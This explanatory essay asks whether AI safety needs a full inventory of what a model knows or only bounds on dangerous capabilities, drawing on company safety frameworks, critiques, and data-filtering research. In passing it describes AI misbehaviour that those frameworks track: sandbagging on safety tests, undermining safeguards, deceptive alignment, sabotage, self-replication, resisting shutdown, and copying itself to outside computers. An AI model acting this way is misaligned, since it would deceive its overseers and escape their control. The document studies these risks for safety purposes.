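# Does AI safety require a full inventory of what a model knows, or only limits on its dangerous capabilities?

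## What is the disagreement about?

A large language model is a program that produces text, code and other output after training on an enormous number of examples, many from the internet. Before the companies that build the most capable models release a new one, they test it for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. No one has a complete list of what the model has learned, and developers and their critics disagree about whether that matters. Developers mostly say that the tests matter more than a complete list, while critics worry about whatever nobody thought to test.

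### How a model learns things that nobody chose

A language model acquires its abilities from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of this process. Developers first collect and clean the data, deleting duplicates, filtering out some harmful material and adjusting the balance of topics and languages. Then, in pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months.

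The model at this point is a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose the data include this sentence from a pharmacology textbook: "The kidneys clear lithium from the body, so a patient with kidney disease needs a lower dose." The training software gives the model the sentence up to "needs a", and the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The software then adjusts the weights to make "lower" slightly more probable. No engineer decided that the model should learn about lithium, and very likely none ever saw the sentence.

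In a later stage called post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, which changes how it responds and can add skills. So developers do influence the content a model learns, but they do it by choosing sources, filters and training tasks. These choices can affect what a model knows. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. But developers who filter data have a record only of what they decided to leave out, not of what the model learned from the rest.

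Developers also cannot read a list of what a model knows off its finished weights. A model spreads information across its many components, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Asking the model is not much better. For example, in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how many individual people it knows, and got the evasive answer "millions to billions".

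They analysed a catalogue that some of them and other researchers had extracted from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The procedure prompts the model for facts about one subject, then for facts about the new names in its reply, and so on. It yielded about 100 million statements on 6.1 million subjects, including some 1.2 million people, and cost over $14,000. About 75% of the statements were accurate. This is the closest thing to an inventory for a commercial model of that class, but it is still a sample. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the procedure, says the method gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, because better prompts might draw out more. Quizzes cover even less. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out that a fixed set of questions cannot reveal knowledge outside those questions.

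### The terms, with one example

Much of the argument depends on words that sound interchangeable but have different meanings. A model whose training data includes pharmacology texts can illustrate all of them.

*Knowledge* is the hardest to pin down. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) cautions against taking the word literally, since a bare model does nothing at bottom except predict sequences and so does not "really" know anything. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, get around the philosophical question with a definition that a computer can check. Take a question with a known answer, collect plausible wrong answers, and use the model to score them all. The degree of knowledge, K, is then

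K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all right–wrong pairs),

averaged over different wordings of the question. If the question is which organ clears lithium, and "the kidneys" outscores four of five wrong organs, K is 0.8.

The scores can come from the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which an outsider can observe, or from a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal computations. Gekhman and colleagues tried both on three small open models, using about 1,700 questions such as who wrote a book or who married whom. They found 40% more knowledge on average with the internal scores than with the observable ones. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The gap ranged from 14% for one model to 57% for another, so we can't assume the average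 holds for today's largest systems. Still, such hidden knowledge is why a *knowledge inventory*, in the strict sense, means a complete list of what a model has learned, whether or not it appears in the model's answers.

A *capability* is a task that a model can carry out under some realistic combination of prompting, tools and further training. The pharmacology model might contain every relevant fact and still fail to plan a drug regimen for someone with weak kidneys and six other prescriptions, because it must also select the right facts, apply them in the right order and do the arithmetic correctly. A model with more gaps in its knowledge might succeed if it can look things up.

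*Elicitation* means trying to bring out the most a model can do. The pharmacology model may answer a plain question with three lines of general advice. It may produce a plan that a pharmacist would accept if it is given a calculator, a database of drug interactions and extra training on a few hundred worked cases. A tester who tried only the plain question could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

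*Propensity* means what a model tends to do or try, as distinct from what it can do. Two models may plan treatment regimens equally well, but one does so only when a doctor asks, while the other offers a regimen to anybody who mentions a headache. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, gives a dangerous example, in which a model obediently helps a malicious user. The harm comes from the model's ability rather than from any fault in its obedience.

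A *threat model* describes how an actor could use a model to cause some harm, including the steps that must succeed along the way. For example, a chain of clinics might want to put the pharmacology model on its front desk but fear that an unqualified person will use it to pose as a pharmacist. The impostor would need access to the model, regimens good enough to pass for professional work, a supply of prescription medicines, and patients who do not check. The model can supply only the regimens. CSIS compares such resources to the rungs of a ladder, some of which each actor already has. Here the model gives a qualified pharmacist no new power to do harm. It gives the impostor one missing rung, the regimens, but not the medicines. Whether a capability is dangerous therefore depends partly on who uses it and what else they have.

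The managers now set a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which they would want stronger safeguards, such as correct plans in half of all difficult cases. Their testers try to establish a *capability bound*, a justified claim that the model's ability does not exceed a stated level. The testers might report that after weeks of elicitation the model solved one difficult case in ten, and that an impostor would have less time and worse tools than they had. The managers choose the threshold, but the bound is a factual claim about the model and can turn out to be false.

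A *safety case* combines all this into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the argument relies on the model being too weak to cause the harm, as it does here, it is called an *inability argument*. The stated use matters a good deal, because evidence that the model plans regimens badly supports letting it book appointments but is a strong reason not to let it write prescriptions.

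In this dispute, a model is "safe" if the chance that it causes a catastrophe is acceptably low. A model that occasionally misstates a dose could injure a patient, and its makers should fix it, but it may still be safe in this sense. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that harm on the relevant scale would mean tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparably grave disruption of the social and political order. There is less agreement about what chance of such harm is acceptable. Some older industries require their systems to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurances of that kind for AI. In practice, people therefore have to judge whether the chance is acceptably low.

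### Three claims

With these terms the dispute comes down to three claims:

1. Developers do not know what they have built. They have no knowledge inventory, and they cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model.
2. Developers need only know that the model stays below danger in a few domains. For each *listed domain*, an area of possible severe harm that a developer or a law names in advance, they need a capability bound that sits under the threshold.
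3. The missing hazard is by definition on no list. An *unlisted hazard*, a route to severe harm that lies outside every listed domain, escapes any test that someone designed for a listed one.

The developers agree that there is no inventory but deny that anybody needs one. In their view, the clinic managers need to know whether their model can plan regimens, not whether it can recite the history of aspirin. If the model cannot plan regimens, the unexamined facts it knows about drugs will not help the impostor, however many there are.

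Critics can accept all of that and still object. Suppose the model is very bad at planning regimens but can work out a person's illnesses from a list of their medicines, and a visitor to the front desk uses it to learn a neighbour's diagnosis. The managers' bound on regimen planning may be sound, but it doesn't cover this leak, because the model is using what it learned from the same pharmacology texts for a different task. A breach of medical privacy is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the objection has the same form whatever the size of the harm.

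The critics are right by definition that a list of hazards leaves out any hazard nobody listed, but people can reasonably disagree about how much this matters. It depends on whether unlisted routes to catastrophic harm exist, and on whether a model that is weak in every listed domain could cause harm through one. The complaint that developers do not know what they have built also covers several kinds of ignorance, from missing facts about what a model contains to uncertainty about what it will try to do, and these may not matter equally.

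### An early statement of both sides

A May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues already contained both positions. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofit groups. They observed that general-purpose models kept displaying abilities that their developers had neither intended nor foreseen. They proposed testing models both for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, by which they meant whether a model tends to use those capabilities to cause harm.

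"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine capabilities to test for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (such as a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) and self-proliferation (the ability to break out of its environment and keep itself running elsewhere). The list is not meant to be exhaustive. It leaves out broadly useful skills such as understanding text, though the paper acknowledges that these might also contribute to harm.

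Shevlane and colleagues added a rule of thumb that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. The developer then doesn't have to determine the model's propensities first, which they expected to be harder. Developers now make a similar argument in reverse, that a model's propensities matter much less if its capabilities are not enough to cause such harm. Shevlane and colleagues did not claim that tests alone could establish that a model lacks those capabilities, and they called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

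They named unknown threat models as one limit of testing. They wrote that it is difficult to anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme harm, particularly for highly capable models that might find creative strategies. An unknown threat model leaves a domain off the list altogether. They also named "capability overhang", an ability that a model has but the research community has not noticed. An overhang in a listed domain makes the bound there too low. Their example was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to work through a problem in intermediate steps.

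In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) challenged two premises on which safety cases often rely. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. The first premise is that a model which shows no dangerous capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that testers will see weaker, precursor abilities before the dangerous ones arrive. Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of ability but cannot prove that it has no more. They also argued that precursor abilities might appear too late to serve as a warning, or at the same time as the dangerous ones.

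They treated unknown risks as a separate problem. They suggested that if a language model's training included genomes as well as text, it might recognise new biological dangers that people had overlooked, and that in general a model's mix of abilities may be so unlike a person's that human experience is a poor guide to what belongs on the list. They conceded to the developers that evaluation could in principle work for the misuse of an existing model, provided the evaluators are better than any attacker at finding what the model can do. They did not think current evaluations met that condition.

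Testing for specific dangers has become company policy. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a *safety framework* in 2025. This is a document that sets out which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does about them. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the thresholds they set.

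## Why do developers test only a short list of domains?

Developers test only a few domains mainly because they believe that only a few abilities could lead to catastrophe. They start with a possible disaster and work back to the abilities a model would need to cause it. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is based on the belief that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. If that is right, most of what a model has learned doesn't affect its safety, and nobody needs to list it.

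### Working back from the disaster

Suppose the disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off a large region's electricity for weeks. The attackers have to find a flaw in the software that runs the grid, write code that exploits it, get past the people and programs that watch for intruders, and keep control long enough to do lasting damage. Suppose they can do everything except find the flaw. Then the model matters only if it can find flaws in well-defended software. Anything else it has learned, such as the history of the country's electrical transformers, is relevant only if it helps find the flaw.

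The same reasoning applies to any route to a catastrophe. Call the route r, and let A(r) be the set of abilities that the route requires and the attackers lack. Then

the model makes r possible only if it has every ability in A(r).

Testers can rule out the route by showing that the model lacks any one ability in A(r), without checking the others or anything else the model knows. One test may rule out several routes. If attacks on a power grid, a hospital network and a bank all require finding flaws in well-defended software, showing that a model can't do this rules out all three.

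This is a good argument against worrying merely because nobody has examined much of what a model knows, and it doesn't require understanding how the model works inside.

But it assumes that the abilities in A(r) are necessary and that the testers have considered every route that matters. No test of the model can establish either premise. Both depend on how well people have thought about the ways a disaster could happen.

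Google DeepMind and OpenAI both based their frameworks on the routes to severe harm that they could foresee, which may not be all the routes there are. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 critique of five companies' policies by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes both companies. In the method it published in February 2025, DeepMind looks for "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause it. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI wanted a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it "could reasonably envision".

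### How companies choose the domains

OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream for "unknown unknowns", in which the company promised to keep looking for categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The version of April 2025 has no such workstream. OpenAI now has a set of Tracked Categories, which it measures whenever it deploys a model that the framework covers. A capability belongs there only if its risk meets five criteria:

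1. *Plausible.* It is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* There is a plausible threat model that ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021 and no access to advanced AI.
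5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

In OpenAI's view, biological weapons meet all five criteria. A slow decline in the quality of public debate would probably not meet the last, however bad it became.

Some capabilities miss one or more of the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI puts these in a separate group called Research Categories and develops threat models and tests for them. The group includes nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, and sandbagging, which means doing worse in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI reviews both groups periodically, so a capability can move from one to the other.

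Anthropic ranks risks where OpenAI filters them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February to assess the danger from all its models together, explains how it chooses threat models. The main consideration is a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood, which amounts to

expected damage = sum of (probability of each harm × size of that harm).

By this measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of ten million deaths counts the same as a 1 in 10 chance of ten thousand deaths, since both come to 1,000 expected deaths. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally. It also looks for a clear role for AI beyond what other technologies already make possible. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging, unless it has a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. It considers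 whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat is likely to arrive without warning.

Anthropic gives a different reason from OpenAI's for keeping its list short. It says that concentrating on a relatively small number of risks is more likely to produce robust safeguards than spreading its staff thinly over many, and that these safeguards often partly generalise. This reasoning does not imply that the other risks are negligible.

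Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds on this basis. Anthropic keeps changing the wording, and in version 3.3 (Anthropic, May 2026) it revised the threshold for novel weapons to better fit the threat model behind it.

California now also requires companies such as OpenAI to have a framework of this kind, under its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, is the company's response to that act and to the European Union's code of practice. Here are the domains in each document:

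| Framework | Domains |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attack; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | Cyber attack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control over a model |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.1, April 2026 | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems that an organisation relies on; automated research in key fields |
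| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; AI research; deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims (exploratory) |

The lists overlap a good deal but don't match. OpenAI tracks cyber attack as a separate domain, whereas none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about it, although Anthropic has staff who monitor how attackers use its models. Anthropic has a threshold for sabotage, while the nearest item in OpenAI's 2025 framework is only a Research Category. So two companies with similar models and methods disagree about which dangers to list. This suggests that the choice depends heavily on judgement, and that a company's list can leave out something a well-informed competitor considers potentially catastrophic. It isn't evidence of hazards that nobody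 has thought of, since both companies know about cyber attack and sabotage.

The entries on AI research are unusual because they partly concern hazards that aren't on the list yet. OpenAI warns that a major acceleration of AI research could produce new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight practices could identify them. Anthropic expects that automated AI research could make all the threats in its table "(and more)" develop very quickly. Testing a model's research ability therefore gives some warning that the rest of the list may soon be out of date, but it doesn't help detect an unlisted hazard that a model already poses without speeding up research.

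SB 53 has made OpenAI's list broader in some ways. The 2026 framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Those thresholds are far lower than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the company's own framework, which OpenAI still uses alongside the new one. The new list also includes radiological weapons, nuclear weapons, and manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025.

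The word "foreseeable" may matter more than the numbers. In ordinary legal usage, a risk can be foreseeable even if the company failed to foresee it, so a developer couldn't necessarily excuse itself by pointing to its short list. But the word wouldn't cover a hazard that no reasonable person would have anticipated, which is the kind that worries the critics most.

### Hazards that nobody can measure yet

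OpenAI's April 2025 changes divided people who follow these policies closely. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, welcomed the end of the "unknown unknowns" category. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that only risks someone can name and measure would count under the new criteria.

There is a decent case for dropping the category. A threshold is useful because crossing it obliges a company to do something, such as delay a release. If no test can tell whether a model has crossed it, a critic can always claim that the model has, and a company in a hurry can always deny it. A promise to look for unknown risks has no threshold. Collman and colleagues pointed out that people can be harmed by dangers they don't know about, as when a scorpion kills an explorer who has never heard of scorpions. They gave OpenAI credit for mentioning unknown unknowns,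 but thought its promise was weak because it undertook only to analyse and track new categories of risk as they emerged.

Mowshowitz's objection is also serious, though. Whether anyone can measure a hazard depends on the available tests, not on how dangerous the hazard is. For example, OpenAI says in its 2026 framework that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting because much of the necessary information is secret. It adds that there are large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, so the risk from a chatbot may well be small. But the secrecy would make the risk hard to measure even if it were large.

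A hazard's category also affects how OpenAI responds to it. Tracked Categories have good tests, and if a model reaches the highest threshold in one, OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Autonomous replication, which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources, resist shutdown and cause severe harm by illegal means, is a Research Category. Its tests are still immature, so it gets more research, and the potential response is to convert it into a Tracked Category.

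OpenAI has softened this difference somewhat. If a model has high capability in a Tracked Category, the company may also require a report on its safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. This includes long-range autonomy, another Research Category. Manipulation is also on the 2026 list, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and has set no capability levels for it. The company thinks that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

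The treatment of manipulation suggests that the "measurable" criterion is useful for deciding which hazards a company should handle with tests and thresholds, but not for deciding which hazards matter. Hazards that fail the criterion may need wider safety margins because nobody can say how close the danger is.

### From the routes we know to the routes that matter

Even a company that took every known hazard seriously, measurable or not, would still have to deal with the ones it had missed. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this central to their critique, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as the authors' own view. They contrast two claims a developer might make. "We have addressed all the pathways we know of" is fairly easy to defend. "We have addressed all the important pathways to catastrophe" would be very valuable, but they argue that the companies' evidence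 doesn't support it. A reader who accepts the first claim can easily come to believe the second.

They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. It helps to avoid the mines you can detect and to get better at detecting them, but you also need a way to avoid the ones you can't detect yet. They found that most of the frameworks made some attempt to address known dangers, but almost none addressed undetected ones. The frameworks have changed since that review, which used OpenAI's 2023 version, but the same argument applies equally to the newer lists.

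DeepMind wanted to identify the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause a given harm. Collman and colleagues also object that there may be no such set, since different abilities could each be enough. For engineered pathogens, they suggest three: very deep practical knowledge of biology, a very strong ability to learn arbitrary skills, or very good long-term planning and delegation. A company that tested only for biological knowledge could miss a model that hires and directs people who have it.

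The example is debatable, since a brilliant planner still needs capable people and a laboratory. Treating each combination of abilities as a separate route, with its own A(r), can also repair the original argument. This settles the doubt about whether an ability is necessary, but it makes the list of routes longer, and testers then have to show that the list includes every combination as well as every disaster.

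Barnett and Thiergart give further reasons to expect gaps. They argue that to rule out misuse, evaluators must be able to identify and reliably address every threat vector a malicious person could exploit, since an attacker needs only one. They add that future systems may learn new abilities on their own, so a model would no longer have a fixed set of capabilities to list. And if AI systems come to do most AI research, human evaluators may not understand that research well enough to know what to test for.

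These arguments seem stronger for misuse by people than for AI systems that plan for themselves. When a person misuses a model with roughly human abilities, someone has to think of the attack, and a good team of testers has a fair chance of thinking of it too. A system that plans for itself better than people can might find a route that no human would think of. Anthropic's habit of checking threats against history is reasonable for human attackers but less reassuring for a system whose abilities differ greatly from those of past attackers, although Anthropic does allow for cases in which AI changes the pattern.

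The critics have shown only that the developers' conclusion doesn't follow from their test results alone, not that an unlisted route to catastrophe exists. The developers might still be right that catastrophes are hard to cause and that most routes require one of a few scarce abilities.

Collman and colleagues propose that each company estimate the total risk it creates, including from pathways nobody has identified, and say how much risk it would accept. They point to NASA, which frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would make it stop. They also point to the petroleum industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into documented ones. That works when the industry survives its accidents. The authors believe that extinction from AI is very likely if development continues, and that it would leave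 no second chance, though they say a reader needn't share that belief to see the gaps.

Nobody has a good way to calculate the chance of something nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues accept that the figure may be a guess and want companies to publish it anyway. A guess wouldn't be much evidence about the real risk, and a company could choose a convenient one. But publishing a guess would at least require the company to state its assumption about the missing routes, instead of leaving readers to suppose that those routes add no risk.

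### Anthropic's claim about what it left out

Anthropic once set itself a standard that would have closed the gap. In the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Collman and colleagues quote it, the company committed to mapping the most likely and consequential threat models for each capability threshold, and to showing convincingly that none of the threat models it left unevaluated carried "a substantial amount of risk".

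Collman and colleagues thought extremely persuasive AI was an obvious counterexample. In the same policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could pose risks but left them out of its commitments because it considered the capability insufficiently understood. Collman and colleagues thought a company could justify leaving persuasion out by arguing that the risk is below a stated percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't yet understand the risk.

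Whether the counterexample works depends on how one reads the policy. The sentence comes from a passage about what Anthropic must do "for each capability threshold", so it may mean only that Anthropic hasn't overlooked an important way of making, say, a biological weapon. If so, it doesn't cover persuasion or any other hazard outside the listed domains, and it offers no reassurance about them. If it instead covers all routes to catastrophe, Anthropic would need an argument for leaving persuasion out.

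There is a further problem with the wording on either reading. Anthropic promised a case that no *single* neglected threat model carries substantial risk, whereas Collman and colleagues argue that it should have made the case for all of them together. The difference can be large. Suppose that there are 40 neglected threat models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each of them looks negligible. But the chance that at least one happens is

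1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%,

which most people would call substantial.

Under version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic no longer has to argue that its list of threat models leaves out nothing important. Each risk report must describe the threat models the company chose, including at least the four in the policy, and state the criteria it used to choose them. This is more candid, because the company presents its list as a matter of priorities, but it also means that the reports support a narrower conclusion.

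In the executive summary of its February 2026 report, Anthropic judges the risk to be low for each of its priority threat models and "with this in mind" concludes that its development and deployment of AI so far pass a cost-benefit test for society. That conclusion also depends on an assumption about the threats that didn't make the list. The old claim would have supplied part of that assumption if Anthropic had been able to support it.

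According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 and raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The report describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic then separates the expected harm through these pathways from the expected harm through any others, and argues that the latter is low.

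The argument rests mostly on how carefully Anthropic searched for ways misalignment could play out, and the eight pathways cover the possibilities it came up with. Collman and colleagues would presumably answer that these are still only the pathways the company knows of. But Anthropic now includes a separate entry for unknown pathways in its calculation, which is close to what they asked for, though that entry is "low" rather than a number. The argument applies only to misalignment, so it leaves open how much risk lies outside the report's three threat models.

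## Would a complete inventory of a model's knowledge show that it is safe?

A complete inventory would not show that a model is safe, even if experts read all of it and found nothing that worried them. Someone might still use the model to do harm by combining facts that are harmless separately, or by giving it information that isn't in its weights. The experts might also have read a dangerous entry without recognising it.

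### Harmless facts can be dangerous together

Suppose the pharmacology model's inventory includes three entries: the kidneys clear lithium from the body, ibuprofen can make the kidneys work less well, and too much lithium is poisonous. Any of them could appear in a student's notes. Together they imply that ibuprofen, a common painkiller, can poison a patient who takes lithium, but none of the entries includes that conclusion.

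Experts who wanted to be sure would therefore have to check the combinations too. A list of n entries contains

n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6 triples,

so 1,000 entries form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. The 100 million statements in the GPT-4.1 catalogue form about 5 quadrillion pairs.

Nearly all the pairs counted in these figures are useless, such as the kidneys' clearance of lithium paired with the birthplace of a minor poet. The figures show that nobody could rule out a dangerous combination by reading the list, but they don't show that one exists.

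An inventory could not include every conclusion that follows from its entries, because the list would be endless, and many of those conclusions would be beyond the model. Which ones the model can reach depends on how well it reasons, and finding that out requires giving it problems to solve.

Models can also combine facts during training without being asked to. If a developer deletes a dangerous fact from the training data, the model may still learn it from hints in other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility with a harmless fact. The researchers gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to predict how far the city was from well-known ones. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples.) No document revealed that City 50337 was Paris, and every known city in the data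 was at least 2,000 km away from it. The researchers did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each.

They then asked the models questions unlike any in the fine-tuning. When asked which city the name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. When asked which food people commonly eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as alternatives, the models put 57% probability on the right one. The models answered without writing out any reasoning that a person could have monitored.

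In another task, the models trained only on the results of individual coin flips. Some trained on a coin that came up heads 70% of the time and others on one that did so 80% of the time, a difference that takes at least 122 flips to detect with 90% confidence. The researchers could tell from a model's answers which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5, and in all 8 for the more capable GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks given to both models.

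This evidence is limited. The models were unreliable on more complicated patterns, and they learned from thousands of tidy examples about a few things, whereas real hints would be rare and buried in irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer anything relevant to safety in this way. Those models are now several generations old, so that judgement may not apply to current ones.

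Later researchers have found similar effects. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from training to make inferences about examples they see later. It also cites findings that models can describe behaviour they have learned only from examples, and that they absorb more from sources that have proved reliable. None of these findings shows a model reconstructing a dangerous fact that someone had removed.

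It also matters when the model makes the inference. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their models learned the city's identity during fine-tuning rather than working it out when asked, because GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when it was given up to 200 of the same documents alongside the question instead of being fine-tuned on them. If so, "City 50337 is Paris" would appear in a perfect inventory of the model but not in one of its training data. The experiment is therefore a bigger problem for developers who try to limit what a model knows by controlling its training data than for someone who can inspect the finished model.

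### An inventory can overstate or understate what a model can do

Some entries in the inventory would describe knowledge that a user can't retrieve. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, small models encoded some right answers that they never produced in 1,000 attempts. The researchers also tried to use this hidden knowledge by picking, from each set of 1,000 answers, the one that their internal classifier scored highest. This gave 12% more correct answers than taking the model's single most likely one. A further 40% improvement was not possible because the model never generated the right answers for the classifier to select.

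An expert who read the inventory would therefore overestimate what an ordinary user could learn from such a model. But knowledge that a model can't state can still be harmful, because someone who had the weights and a shortlist of possible answers might train a similar classifier to recognise the right one. A model can also recall facts it can't use, like the pharmacology model that couldn't plan a drug regimen.

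An inventory can also make a model look weaker than it is, because many models can search the web or read documents that a user supplies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one who had it. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. An accurate inventory of those models would have shown that the knowledge was missing, even though they could use it when it was supplied.

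O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a document with a search tool could read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. That seems right when the answer is in a single abstract, but it is less reassuring when the user has 300 technical papers and needs the model to work out which ones matter and how they fit together.

### Someone has to decide which entries are dangerous

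Reading the GPT-4.1 catalogue at one statement per second, without sleeping, would take more than three years. Software could search it instead, but someone would have to specify what to look for. That is hardest for dual-use knowledge, which is valuable for legitimate science but can also be used to cause harm. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that harmful and benign knowledge in dual-use fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so a keyword search can't separate them.

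Researchers at Anthropic ran into this difficulty when they tried to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several automatic classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model given written instructions about what counted as harmful, did best on their test documents. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means catching every harmful document with no false alarms.

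But it didn't work when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check what a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged in real training data. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on all the data. They suggest that real documents differ from their test documents, which a language model had written. They also suspect that the definition of harm is too nuanced for simple instructions. The first classifier, which had learned from labelled examples, worked better on its own.

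A better classifier would still need a definition of harm, because filtering doesn't determine which information is dangerous. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, observes that data filters can remove whatever someone considers unwanted. A government could use one to hide a massacre as easily as a developer could use one to hide a recipe for nerve gas.

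Experts can't judge whether an entry is dangerous without a threat model. The entries about lithium and ibuprofen, for example, mostly protect patients, and a poisoner could find the same warning on a leaflet. To build a threat model, the experts would have to do the same work that developers already do when they choose which domains to test. If they overlooked a route to catastrophe, they could miss the entries that made it possible.

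### Removing what a model shouldn't know

A full inventory isn't feasible, but a developer can describe the dangerous knowledge in one listed domain and remove matching text before training. This produces a partial inventory of what the model *doesn't* know.

O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology. They screened over 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms fairly specific to the subject, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that worked on the project with the UK AI Security Institute. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They deliberately removed too much rather than too little. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining documents.

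O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with a public multiple-choice test on weapons-related biology, which asks about relatively harmless facts as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made harder versions. In one of these, the model scored each answer separately without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

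Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen and colleagues compared models that trained with and without the text that their chosen classifier had flagged. The score on questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing alone would score 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

The filtered model therefore kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which was small to begin with. Scores for general knowledge, science, code, prose and mathematics didn't drop significantly. Chen and colleagues left for later work the question of whether fine-tuning or supplied documents could restore what the filter had removed.

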